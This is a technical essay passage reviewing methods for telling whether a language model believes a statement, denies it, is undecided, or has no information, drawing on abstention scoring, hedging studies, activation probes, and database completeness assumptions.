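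Allen and colleagues describe the result for 1492 as incompleteness in the model's knowledge. That seems wrong to me, because the model knew enough about the dispute to explain why it wouldn't give a verdict. They also expect "neither" when someone asks whether "compound7" is addictive, because that label doesn't refer to anything the model could have learned about. In the report's terms, the model is undecided about 1492 and has no attitude about compound7, but the pair is the same in both cases. An evaluator would have to read the model's explanations to tell them apart.

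"Neither" can also result from a failure of recall. Allen and colleagues often give the model a bare formula instead of a sentence. They suggest that a formula such as "Monitored(warfarin)" may not prompt the model to recall what it knows about the drug. Rewriting the formula as an ordinary sentence would be an easy way to check this.

The pair ⟨0, 0⟩ also has to come from actual replies. If evaluators used it as the default for every statement, untested statements would look like ones on which the model had no view.

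### Accuracy, coverage and cost

The researchers compared two-sided questioning with the forced choice between "TRUE" and "FALSE". They counted "neither" and "both" as abstentions, and defined coverage as the share of pairs where the model didn't abstain. They measured accuracy by macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and averages the result over the true and false verdicts. Random guessing would score about 0.5 here.

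The larger models were Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The smaller ones were Llama 4 Scout, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

| | Macro F1, forced choice | Macro F1, two-sided | Coverage, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, larger models | 0.633 | 0.699 | 59% |
| GPQA, smaller models | 0.559 | 0.608 | 50% |
| SimpleQA, larger models | 0.657 | 0.736 | 58% |
| SimpleQA, smaller models | 0.570 | 0.624 | 50% |

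On average, two-sided questioning raised macro F1 by 0.062 and lowered coverage by 46 percentage points. It also used about twice as many tokens and took 2.5 to 3 times as long.

The gain in accuracy is hard to interpret because the two-sided score leaves out the pairs on which the model abstained. For the larger models on SimpleQA, if we read the scores as rough percentages of correct verdicts, two-sided questioning was roughly 74% correct on the 58% of pairs it covered, and forced verdicts were roughly 66% correct on all pairs. If the forced verdicts were also 74% correct on the covered pairs, they were about 55% correct on the rest, which is close to guessing. In that case, two-sided questioning didn't make any verdict more accurate. It only identified the pairs where the model was nearly guessing, which is still useful for finding where it has no view.

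A fairer comparison would also drop the forced-choice method's least confident 42% of verdicts. Allen and colleagues argue that models' confidence scores are too poorly calibrated for this, but they don't report trying it.

### Leading questions

"Both" was the more common abstention, at about 30% of the pairs, while "neither" made up about 11% with the larger models and 20% with the smaller ones. If we took the replies at face value, we would conclude that the models hold contradictory views on nearly a third of the material.

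But these shares depended heavily on the prompt. The researchers used a short version of each prompt, a longer one with steps for the model to follow, and a third that added worked examples. The table gives the percentage of SimpleQA pairs that came out as "both" or "neither" with the short and step-by-step prompts.

| | Both, short | Both, step-by-step | Neither, short | Neither, step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
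| GPT-4o | 6 | 56 | 20 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9 | 44 | 15 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 25 | 45 | 14 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4 | 15 | 51 | 47 |

The wording of the longer prompts probably explains much of this. In the verification prompt, the researchers told the model to look for positive evidence and not to find fault. In the refutation prompt, they told it to focus on "building an affirmative case for why the answer is incorrect". A capable debater could follow both instructions for almost any statement without believing both sides.

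Changing only the instructions removed about nine-tenths of GPT-4o's "both" answers. Allen and colleagues attribute such answers to contradictions in the model's knowledge, which no rewording of the statement could resolve, and that may be true of some of them. In their analysis by topic, which used the step-by-step prompts, GPT models almost never answered "neither", and they treat this as a characteristic of those models. With the short prompts, however, GPT-4o answered "neither" for a fifth of the pairs.

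Evaluators who want to separate "false" from "neither" should use short, neutral prompts and test them on invented people first. If a model says it refutes claims about the marriages of invented cellists, the same answer about Marsh's marriage isn't good evidence that it believes the claim is false.

### When it pays to say "I don't know"

Even a neutral prompt that clearly allows the model to abstain may not produce an "I don't know" if the model's training has rewarded guessing. Kalai and colleagues explain how ordinary test scoring rewards it. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. An answer with probability *c* of being correct therefore earns *c* points on average, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever *c* is above zero. For example, a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being someone's birthday, so guessing one scores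 higher on average than abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth could give partial credit, but possibly less than a fair answer containing made-up facts would get.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and would guess a quarter of the others correctly. The model that abstains on the other 40 scores 60, and the model that guesses scores 70. Developers who select or train models for high scores on such tests will tend to get models that guess.

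The proposed remedy is to subtract points for errors and to state the penalty in the prompt. If a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, the average gain from answering is

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *c*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *c*)*t*, which simplifies to *c* − *t*. So answering raises the model's expected score only when its confidence in its best answer is above *t*.

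With *t* at 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points (the paper gives 2, apparently by mistake). A model that is 80% confident averages 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering. One that is 70% confident averages 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain. In the earlier example, the model that guesses would now score 70 − 30 × 3 = −20, while the one that abstains would still score 60.

For yes-or-no questions, *t* has to be above 0.5 to make any difference. If a model has a credence of 0.4 that Marsh is married, it should have a credence of 0.6 that she isn't. At *t* = 0.5, an error loses one point, so answering "no" still earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average. At *t* = 0.75, an error loses three points, so the same answer loses 0.6 points on average and the model should abstain. The model would therefore appear to deny that she is married under one scoring rule and to have no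 definite view under the other, even though its credence hasn't changed.

An evaluator can use this by asking the question with several values of *t*. If the model answers "no" at 0.55 but abstains at 0.75, its credence that Marsh is unmarried should be between those values. If it abstains at every value above 0.5, its credence should be close to 0.5, though we can't tell from this whether it has read conflicting articles about her or nothing at all.

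These inferences assume that the model understands the rule and acts on it. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models do, and suggest checking by comparing accuracy and error rates at different thresholds. A model might have such a strong learned tendency to guess that a sentence about penalties has little effect.

Developers can also change the scoring during training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes training that asks the model for a confidence score with each answer and adds a reward based on the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not). One might worry that a model could do well by giving answers that are certainly wrong and stating a confidence of zero. Suppose, however, that the reward is one point for a correct answer minus the Brier score. If the model honestly states its confidence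 *c*, it earns on average

$$c - \big[c(1-c)^2 + (1-c)c^2\big] = c - c(1-c) = c^2$$

Under this reward, an answer that is certain to be wrong scores zero, and a better answer always scores higher. A model with no idea who Marsh's husband is would therefore still do best to name someone, with a confidence near zero. An evaluator who recorded the name but not the confidence would attribute to the model a belief it doesn't have.

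### Do hedging words track ignorance?

In ordinary conversation, models express uncertainty more often through phrases like "I'm not sure" or "perhaps" than through numbers. Such a phrase may mean that the model is undecided or has no attitude, or it may be a habit of style.

In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a 318-million-parameter model entirely on Classical Chinese, the literary language used in China until the early 20th century. They then counted expressions of uncertainty, such as "not known" and "never heard of", in its answers. The rate was 8.3% for questions on familiar subjects and 3.5% for unfamiliar ones, so the model hedged more when it was more likely to know the answer.

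They trace this to the etiquette of the training texts, where a minister may begin with "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed, confident answer. The model learned to use such formulas in the kinds of exchange where they usually appear.

If those rates held generally, and the model were equally likely to be familiar or unfamiliar with a subject, a hedge would lower the probability of unfamiliarity from 50% to 3.5/(3.5 + 8.3), or about 30%. An evaluator who took a hedge as a sign of unfamiliarity would update in the wrong direction. The absence of a hedge would raise the probability only to 51%.

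The finding isn't very secure. Chen and colleagues compared the rates at seven points in a single training run, so the measurements aren't independent, and they call the result suggestive. The model may also have failed to recognize some unfamiliar questions as questions. When asked what the internet is, for example, it continued with bureaucratic prose about manufacturing.

Seven other small models, four English and three Japanese, showed no significant difference in either direction. The English ones hedged about 4% of the time on both kinds of question, and the Japanese ones almost never hedged. This supports the more modest claim that models trained only to predict text don't necessarily hedge more when they know less.

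All eight models were tiny by current standards, and none had received further training on instructions or human feedback. Such training can connect hedges to accuracy. Chen and colleagues cite Lin and colleagues, who trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in words and got well-calibrated results. But further training can also weaken that connection. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, so models trained on their ratings can learn to sound confident.

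Evaluators therefore have to measure how strongly a hedge indicates ignorance in each model. Suppose a model says "I'm not sure" in 50% of its answers about invented cellists and 5% of its answers about musicians it certainly knows. The same phrase in an answer about Marsh would then multiply the odds that the model knows nothing about her marriage by ten. If both rates were 30%, the phrase would leave those odds unchanged.

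## Do models encode "no information" differently from "false"?

A model's activations might track its ignorance even if its hedges don't. The model could process a sentence it has no information about differently from one it holds false. An activation probe could then find the propositions towards which the model has no attitude, whatever the model writes about them. A probe that sorts statements only into true and false can't do this, so Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, built one with a third class.

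### One axis for true and false

Let *K* be the information that a model acquired in training, and let P(φ | *K*) be the support that *K* gives to a statement φ. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that two-class truth probes rest on the assumption that

$$P(\varphi \mid K) = 1 - P(\lnot\varphi \mid K)$$

If support for a statement and support for its negation are assumed to add up to 1, weak support for the statement counts as strong support for its negation. Suppose the training text never mentioned whether Elena Marsh has a sister, and the model's support is 0.1 for "she has a sister" and 0.1 for "she doesn't". These add up to only 0.2. A two-class probe still outputs a single number for the first statement, and if that number is below 0.5, the evaluator records that the model denies she has a sister.

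Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad replace the two classes with three, using a threshold ζ for truth and a threshold ξ for falsehood:

- True: P(φ | *K*) is at least ζ.
- False: P(¬φ | *K*) is at least ξ.
- Neither: both fall short of their thresholds.

With both thresholds at 0.8, the statement about Marsh's sister comes out as "neither".

However, if "support" means the credence of a coherent believer, the equation is a law of probability, and "neither" covers values between 0.2 and 0.8. A single axis therefore has room for a third class, but a single number can't distinguish conflicting evidence from no evidence. Measuring support for and against a claim separately could, because conflicting articles might give 0.6 and 0.6, while an absence of information might give 0.1 and 0.1. The three-way definition loses this distinction because it puts both cases in "neither".

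Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested a two-class probe on Llama 3 8B with statements about invented cities, which the model can't know about. The probe classified most of them as confidently true or confidently false, so evaluators couldn't have recognized those statements by looking for scores in the middle of the axis.

### Three statements through the new probe

The researchers wrote 22,655 statements about the locations of cities, the uses of drugs and the meanings of words. They took the true and false ones from databases and dictionaries. For the "neither" class, they generated new names from the letter patterns of real ones and removed any that turned out to exist. We can follow one statement of each kind, in slightly shortened form:

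- True: Riga is in Latvia.
- False: Dharān is in Ecuador.
- Neither: Staakess, an invented city, is in Marbate, an invented country.

Most earlier probes read only the last token of a statement. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad thought the signal might be clearer at the token that completes the claim, such as "Latvia". Their method, sAwMIL (sparse-aware multiple-instance learning), therefore starts with the activations of every token. It treats each statement as a bag of vectors and assumes only a few carry the signal.

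They trained a separate probe for each class. The is-true probe learns in three stages:

1. The Riga statement is a positive bag, and the other two are negative bags. The researchers fit a support vector machine, a linear classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes. It tries to give every token in the negative bags a score of −1 or less. For a positive bag of *n* tokens, it only tries to make the average score at least (2 − *n*)/*n*, which is the average if one token scores 1 and the rest score −1. With ten tokens, that is −0.8.
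2. The classifier scores every token in the true statements. The researchers relabel a token as positive if it is among the highest-scoring ones and also belongs to the part that completes the claim. "Latvia" may qualify, but "Riga" can't. All other tokens become negative.
3. The researchers drop the grouping into statements and train an ordinary support vector machine on the relabeled tokens. This gives the final is-true direction.

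For the is-false probe, the Dharān statement is the positive bag, and for the is-neither probe, the Staakess statement is. A last step rescales the three scores and turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Statement | True | False | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riga is in Latvia | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Dharān is in Ecuador | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
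| Staakess is in Marbate | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

These numbers aren't yet trustworthy as measures of confidence, so the researchers add conformal prediction, a method that replaces a single label with a set of plausible ones. For each candidate label *y*, they compute how badly it fits:

$$s(y) = \frac{1 - \big(p_y - \max_{k \neq y} p_k\big)}{2}$$

For Riga and "true", *s* is (1 − 0.90)/2 = 0.05. For Staakess, it is (1 − 0.40)/2 = 0.30 for "neither" and 0.70 for "false". The researchers also compute *s* for the correct label of every statement in a separate calibration set. They keep a candidate label only if more than about a tenth of the calibration scores are at least as high as that label's score.

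Suppose that puts the cutoff at 0.4. The three sets are then {true}, {false} and {neither}. If the probabilities for Staakess had been 0.04, 0.46 and 0.50, "neither" would have scored 0.48 and "false" 0.52. Both are above the cutoff, so the set would have been empty and the probe would have abstained. An abstention means the probe couldn't classify the statement, while "neither" is a finding about the model. Two-class probes can't distinguish the two, and in the comparisons, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad counted these probes' abstentions as "neither".

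The method guarantees that the set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time on average, as long as the calibration and test statements come from the same distribution. But the "correct" label is the one in the dataset, so the statement about Dharān counts as "false" even if a small model has never encountered Dharān and has no attitude about its location. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad criticize earlier work for training on labels that describe the world instead of the model, but their own probe still has this problem, even with conformal prediction.

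### How well it worked

The researchers tested 16 open models with about 3 to 15 billion parameters. They scored performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every label is right and about 0 for random guessing. The table shows the range across models. For comparison, the last row gives the score of a hypothetical probe that labels every real statement correctly and splits the invented ones evenly between true and false.

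| Method | Cities | Drugs | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 0.00 to 0.82 | 0.02 to 0.52 | −0.06 to 0.35 |
| Two-class probe (mean difference) | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.48 to 0.60 | about 0.4 |
| sAwMIL | 0.98 to 1.00 | 0.83 to 0.88 | 0.83 to 0.93 |
| Perfect on real statements only | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.51 |

With statements about cities, the two-class probe did about as well as the hypothetical one. It probably erred mainly on the invented statements, which fits the errors that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad report. With statements about drugs, it must also have confused true statements with false ones.

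In direct prompting, the model chose from a numbered list of answers that included "neither". Models tended to overuse one label, and Qwen 2.5 14B's chat version chose "false" too often. A model that recognized "Staakess" as an invented name could reasonably call the statement false, since a city that doesn't exist isn't located anywhere. The extra "false" answers therefore may not show that the model denied things about which it had no view. Small changes to the instructions also had large effects on some models.

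The scores for sAwMIL leave out the statements on which it abstained. When the researchers counted every statement, it averaged 0.96 for cities, 0.79 for drugs and 0.87 for words. When they trained the probe on one subject and tested it on another, its averages ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

The two-class probes saw no invented statements in training, so a fairer comparison for sAwMIL is an ordinary three-class support vector machine trained on the last token. It did about as well as sAwMIL when both read only that token, so most of the improvement over the two-class probes seems to come from training on examples of the third class. sAwMIL's more elaborate training helped when the probe had to search the whole statement and when it had to work on a new subject.

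The near-perfect scores on cities may also be partly due to repeated names. The researchers made 876 affirmative statements from 219 invented cities, four per city. They kept each city-country pair within one part of the data, but a city such as "Staakess" could still appear with one country in training and another in the test. Repetition can't explain the success on new subjects, where the invented names were different.

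### Steering and the angle between the directions

To find out whether models use the is-true direction, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad stopped a statement just before its last part, as in "The city of Riga is located in". They shifted the activation at the last token along the direction, forwards in one run and backwards in another. Each time, they measured the change Δ in the log-probability of the correct continuation and of a random one of the same length. The effect they wanted was

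$$(\Delta^{+}_{\text{correct}} - \Delta^{-}_{\text{correct}}) - (\Delta^{+}_{\text{random}} - \Delta^{-}_{\text{random}})$$

Suppose the forward shift raises the log-probability of "Latvia" by 0.5 and the backward shift lowers it by 0.4, a difference of 0.9. The same shifts raise the log-probability of the random continuation by 0.2 and lower it by 0.1, a difference of 0.3. The effect is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Subtracting the random continuation's difference removes any influence the shift has on all continuations alike.

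With the larger of two shifts, steering with the three-class probe had a statistically significant effect in 41 of the 48 combinations of model and dataset. The two-class mean-difference probe had one in 24. TTPD, a two-class probe that also accounts for negation, had one in 40, so the steering results give little reason to prefer the three-class probe to TTPD. These counts include significant effects in either direction, so they don't show that every forward shift made the correct answer more likely.

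More importantly, the researchers steered only along directions for truth, not along the is-neither direction, so the experiment provides no evidence that a model uses the is-neither signal. A next step would be to test whether shifting activations along that direction makes a model say "I don't know" about Riga.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also compared the is-true and is-false directions, which would be 180 degrees apart if truth and falsehood were exact opposites. They measured the pair's effective rank, which is 1 for directions on a single line and 2 for equally long directions at right angles. It was 1.93 for sAwMIL and 1.73 for the ordinary support vector machine. On the usual definitions, 1.93 corresponds to an angle of roughly 105 to 120 degrees between directions of equal length. They conclude that models don't encode truth and falsehood symmetrically.

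I don't think the angle supports this conclusion, because each direction separates one class from both of the others and so also depends on the invented statements. Suppose the activations for true, false and invented statements form three clusters at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The is-true direction points from the middle of the opposite side to the true corner, and the is-false direction does the same for the false corner. The angle between them is 120 degrees, even though the true and false clusters are mirror images and a two-class probe would separate them along a single axis.

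The angle suggests that the invented statements lie off the line between true and false, as we would expect if models encode a third signal. But any other property that sets these statements apart, such as their strange names, would have the same effect.

Separate evidence suggests that truth involves more than one direction. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) searched for sets of directions that could each change a model's verdict on simple facts. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, they found five perpendicular directions, and removing random combinations of them from the activations reversed the verdict every time. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, the reversal rate fell from 100% with one or two directions to 27% with five. But they allowed only "Yes" and "No" as answers, so several directions can affect the choice between true and false without any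 of them marking a lack of information.

### Unknown facts or unfamiliar names?

Every "neither" statement in the three datasets contains two invented names. The is-neither probe could therefore succeed by detecting unusual strings of letters, even if the model doesn't represent whether it has information about the claim. Success on new subjects doesn't rule this out, because an invented drug name is as unfamiliar as an invented city name. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that these statements are stand-ins for missing knowledge and need further validation.

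A simple control would pair real names with invented ones. A model that has learned where Riga is should encode "Riga is located in Marbate" as false, or at least differently from a statement it has no information about. If the probe still labeled the statement "neither", it would probably be detecting the invented name "Marbate".

A model can lack a definite view because it has no attitude on a question or because it is undecided, and even a probe that passed this control might detect only the first state. A model that has never processed the name Staakess has no attitude about where it is, and hasn't weighed any evidence. The definition of "neither" also covers contested claims, on which a model might be undecided, but the datasets contain none. The results so far are therefore evidence at most of a signal for "no attitude".

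### Recognizing the subject

Models seem to encode whether they can recall facts about a named entity. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find directions that indicate this for athletes, films and other entities. Steering along these directions could make a model refuse questions about known entities, or invent facts about unknown ones when it would otherwise have refused. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, but the directions also affected refusals in the chat version, so chat training probably reused an existing mechanism.

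This is stronger causal evidence than Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad have for their is-neither direction. It could also explain their result, since a model that recognizes neither Staakess nor Marbate might activate the same mechanism.

If a model doesn't recognize Elena Marsh at all, that is good evidence that it has no attitude about her sister. But recognizing Marsh doesn't show that the model has any information about her sister. The signal would still indicate a known entity if the model knew her recordings well and nothing about her family. It would do the same if the model were undecided because it had read conflicting articles about Marsh, so it can't reveal indecision either.

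### Expecting to answer correctly

A probe that reads the whole question might do better, because the question includes the attribute as well as the person. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded a model's activations at the last token of a question, before the model wrote anything. They averaged the activations for questions that it went on to answer correctly (μ₊) and for those it got wrong (μ₋). The difference *w* = μ₊ − μ₋ gives a direction, and the score for a new question with activation *h* is

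$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{\big(h - \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_+ + \mu_-)\big)\cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

They trained the direction on trivia questions, using six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and then tested it on other subjects. Its AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.73 to 0.88 for questions about which country a city is in, 0.68 to 0.83 for people's birth years, and 0.59 to 0.77 for Olympic gold medals. It was only 0.50 to 0.60 on a set of math word problems.

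A classifier that saw only the wording of the question predicted whether the model would answer trivia correctly better than the internal direction did for five of the six models. But the internal direction almost always did better on cities, birth years and medals, so it probably contains some information about what the particular model knows, in addition to which questions are hard for models in general.

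Some models occasionally replied "I don't know", although the prompt urged them to answer. The questions that produced this reply scored even lower than those the model answered incorrectly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the direction therefore also measures confidence. But they counted "I don't know" as incorrect when they trained the direction. If such replies were common in the training data, they would have shifted the average for incorrect answers towards their own, and their very low scores would be less surprising.

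The individual cases fit the idea that the direction tracks confidence fairly well. For Mistral 7B, the highest-scoring correct answers included the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. One high-scoring wrong answer was 1892 for A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882. The direction might therefore track how familiar the person is. Researchers could check this by comparing questions about the same person that the model can and can't answer.

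A low score could mean either "undecided" or "no attitude". A model that has read two different birth years for someone is likely to answer wrongly, and so is a model that has read none. The score also applies to an open question, not a particular proposition. A model may have no idea when in the 1880s Milne was born and still firmly deny that he was born in 1300.

### Recall and truth

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) examined more closely what such signals measure. They asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to complete 12,293 factual sentences. For each wrong answer, they blocked the network's attention to the subject's name and measured how much the output distribution changed. If the change exceeded the average for correct answers, they called the error "associated", and otherwise "unassociated".

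Saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago is an associated error. The training text mentions Obama and Chicago together so often that the model answers "Chicago" even when asked for his birthplace. An unassociated error might be saying that the obscure Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, an answer that depends little on her name. Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

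Probes easily distinguished the unassociated errors from correct answers but had trouble with the associated ones. The table gives each method's AUROC for Llama.

| Method | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probe, last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, not whether the result is true. The page views support this conclusion, because they identified unassociated errors nearly as well as the activation probe did, despite containing no information about the model. Many of those errors were about obscure subjects. Unassociated errors made up 94% of the answers about the least popular subjects and 34% of those about the most popular.

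Training a model to refuse had the same limit. After training on unassociated errors, Llama refused 82% of new unassociated cases but only 28% of associated ones. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

The boundary between the two kinds of error is somewhat arbitrary. The threshold is an average over correct answers, so many correct answers must fall below it, and an error just under it may have depended heavily on the subject's name. Still, associated errors resembled correct answers on several measures that the researchers hadn't used to sort them, such as the strength of the activations at the subject's name.

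This finding is a bigger problem for detecting false statements than for learning what a model believes. A model that recalls "Chicago" when asked where Obama was born may hold a false belief, and we wouldn't expect a false belief to look different from a true one inside the network. A lack of recall could instead indicate "no attitude". If a model names a sister for Marsh and the answer hardly depends on Marsh's name, the model probably made her up.

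Strong recall is harder to interpret. It may come from related information that doesn't settle the question, as when a model recalls much about Marsh's recordings and then supplies a common first name for her sister. An undecided model should also show strong recall, since it would have learned information supporting both answers. Unlike a model with a settled view, it might divide its probability between the two. Cheang and colleagues didn't test conflicting information, so this is a guess.

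### What would settle the question

A decisive test needs statements that contain familiar names but that the model has no information about. Researchers could choose people for whom a model reliably answers a question about one attribute but shows no sign of having encoded another, even when given a helpful passage. They would then write a true and a false statement about each attribute. A probe that detects missing information should label the statements about the known attribute "true" and "false", and both statements about the unknown attribute "neither".

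Events after the training data ends are another source of statements, as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest. Researchers could use statements about who won an election held after a model's training ended. They should choose close contests between two familiar candidates, because a model can reasonably give an outsider a low chance of winning, and "false" would then be a fair label for the claim that the outsider won. A later model trained on news of the result would be a useful control. Its probe should classify the same statements as "true" or "false".

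Neither source separates "undecided" from "no attitude". To test for the difference, researchers could train three copies of one model on articles about an invented cellist with an ordinary name. The first copy's articles would say that she has a sister. Half of the second copy's articles would say that she has a sister, and half that she is an only child. The third copy would get the same number of articles, but none would mention her family.

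The researchers would then give all three copies the same sentence, which names the cellist and says she has a sister. Because the wording and the familiarity of the name would be the same for each copy, any difference would have to come from what the copies had learned about her family. A signal for "no attitude" should appear only in the third copy. If it appeared equally in the second and third, it would indicate the lack of a settled view, and evaluators would need another way to tell whether the model had any evidence.

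## How to score and report attributes that were never tested

Even with a test that could tell all four states apart, evaluators would still have to decide what to record for the attributes they never tested. Suppose they list 100 attributes, all of them beliefs about musicians' families, such as "believes that Elena Marsh is married". They test 60 and find 24. If the test never errs, they could report any of the following:

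- 24%, if every attribute they didn't find counts as absent (24/100).
- 40%, if they leave the untested attributes out (24/60).
- Between 24% and 64%, if they assume nothing about the other 40. The model might have none of those (24/100) or all of them (64/100).

### Counting whatever is missing as false

The 24% comes from the closed-world assumption, which *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) illustrates with an airline database that lists every flight and the cities it connects. If there is no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, a clerk can conclude that the flight doesn't connect those cities. The assumption also keeps databases much shorter, because they can omit negative facts, which far outnumber positive ones in most domains. In another of Reiter's examples, four teachers and three students make 12 possible pairs, and the database lists only the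 four in which the teacher teaches the student.

Reiter warns that the rule "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". A school that didn't know whether one of its teachers taught a certain student couldn't use the rule.

Evaluations sometimes meet this condition. If a program logs every tool an agent uses, and the log has no entry for the email tool, the agent didn't use it. The rule is also reasonable if evaluators skipped the 40 attributes because a reliable screening had already excluded them. Otherwise, 24% is only a minimum. A minimum may be enough to show that a model has learned a good deal about musicians, but not to show that it lacks a dangerous attribute.

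The closed-world rule can also contradict what the evaluators know. If they establish that a model has one of two hidden goals, but not which one, the rule marks both as absent because neither has been recorded as found. Reiter describes the same problem in logic, where a database that contains "A or B", but neither A nor B separately, becomes inconsistent under the rule.

Even where the rule is safe, it supports only a claim of non-belief, not a claim that the model denies the proposition.

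### Counting whatever is missing as unknown

Under the open-world assumption, a missing entry means "unknown". Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023) explain in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* that most large knowledge bases (databases of facts, such as Wikidata) use this rule because they can't contain every fact. The rule doesn't treat missing facts as false, but it means a database that lists only positive facts can never answer "no". A search for Nobel Peace Prize winners who aren't US citizens would return nobody, because any winner might have a US citizenship that the database is missing.

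If evaluators recorded only their 24 positive findings, the other 76 attributes would all be unknown, and the bounds would be 24% to 100%. Recording the 36 negative results as well lowers the upper bound to 64%.

That is an example of a middle rule, which treats a record as complete only where someone has reason to think it is. Razniewski and colleagues use the term "completeness assertion" for a statement that part of a record is complete. For example, one might state that a knowledge base lists everyone Marie Curie advised. Anyone not on the list then counts as someone she didn't advise, but whether she had pets remains unknown. For an evaluation, the assertion would list the attributes that the evaluators tested.

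An easier version, the partial completeness assumption, infers completeness from the record itself. If the record lists any of Curie's awards, the rule treats the list as complete. If it lists none, the rule treats the number as unknown. This works well for birthplaces, since everyone has exactly one, but less well for marriages. Researchers combined the assumption with other clues, such as how popular a person is, to predict which entries were complete. They scored 90 to 100% on nine out of ten relations, but had trouble predicting whether someone had more spouses than the record showed. Similarly, if a model names one husband for Marsh, evaluators shouldn't assume that it believes she has had no others.

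Completeness assertions can also go out of date, so some include a date, as in "Nobel Prize winners are complete until 2023". Evaluators would similarly need to name the model version, because further training can change what the model believes.

### When the tested attributes can stand for the rest

If *u* is the share of the 40 untested attributes that the model has, its share of all 100 is

$$0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4u = 0.24 + 0.4u$$

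This equals 40% only when *u* is also 40%. Evaluators can expect the two shares to be close if they chose the 60 attributes at random. The standard error would then be about 4 percentage points, giving a 95% range of roughly 32 to 48%. The random choice is the only reason this range is much narrower than 24 to 64%.

Evaluators often test what they already suspect, or what is easy to write questions about. Suppose that half of the 100 attributes concern well-known musicians and half concern obscure ones. The evaluators test 40 of the first kind and find 20 (50%), then test 20 of the second kind and find 4 (20%). The total is still 24 out of 60, or 40%, but weighting the two halves equally gives 35%. Even this estimate assumes that the evaluators chose which attributes to test at random within each half.

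*Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion* (2023) shows that a model's score can depend heavily on which facts are tested. Earlier benchmarks had suggested that language models could supply many of the facts missing from knowledge bases, but BERT did considerably worse when researchers tested it on a more realistic version of that task. BERT is now very old, but a new model can also do better on the facts that benchmark writers choose than on those they leave out.

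If evaluators predict an untested attribute from the model's other answers, they should mark it as predicted and report how accurate such predictions have been.

### Correcting for an imperfect test

So far, the test has never made a mistake. Suppose instead that it has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. If the model has a share π of the tested attributes, the share *q* that the test reports should be

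$$q = \text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - \pi)$$

The first term counts the attributes that the test correctly finds, and the second counts its false positives. Solving for π gives

$$\pi = \frac{q + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.4 + 0.9 - 1}{0.8 + 0.9 - 1} = \frac{0.3}{0.7} \approx 0.43$$

The model probably has about 26 of the 60 tested attributes. The test detects 21 of these, misses 5, and wrongly reports 3 of the other 34, which gives the observed total of 24. Counting none or all of the 40 untested attributes as present then gives bounds of about 26% and 66% of all 100 attributes, compared with 24% and 64% before correcting for test errors.

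The correction is small here because the misses and false positives nearly cancel out. With a sensitivity of 0.5, the same 24 findings would imply that the model had 75% of the tested attributes. With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of only 0.6, they would imply that it had none, because 60 tests of a model with none of the attributes would produce 24 false positives on average.

Dividing by 0.7 also makes any random error in the 40% about 1.4 times as large. The formula corrects only the total, so evaluators still wouldn't know which of their 24 findings were false.

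### Benchmarks where the right answer is nothing

The LM-KBC challenge is a series of competitions to build knowledge bases from language models. For each subject and relation, such as a person and their place of death, a program has to return the complete set of answers. *Prompting as Probing* (2022) describes the first dataset, which had 12 relations. For five of these, the correct set could be empty. For example, many of the people were still alive and had no place of death. *LLM2KB* (2023) reports that the next year's dataset had 21 relations and 1,940 records in each of its three parts.

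Including empty sets makes the task more realistic, but an empty set can mean two things. *REAP* (2026), a recent system for this kind of task, returns one either when the property doesn't exist or when there isn't enough evidence for it. That makes sense for a system that would otherwise invent answers. But when it returns no place of death for someone, we can't tell whether the model holds that the person is alive or has no information about them.

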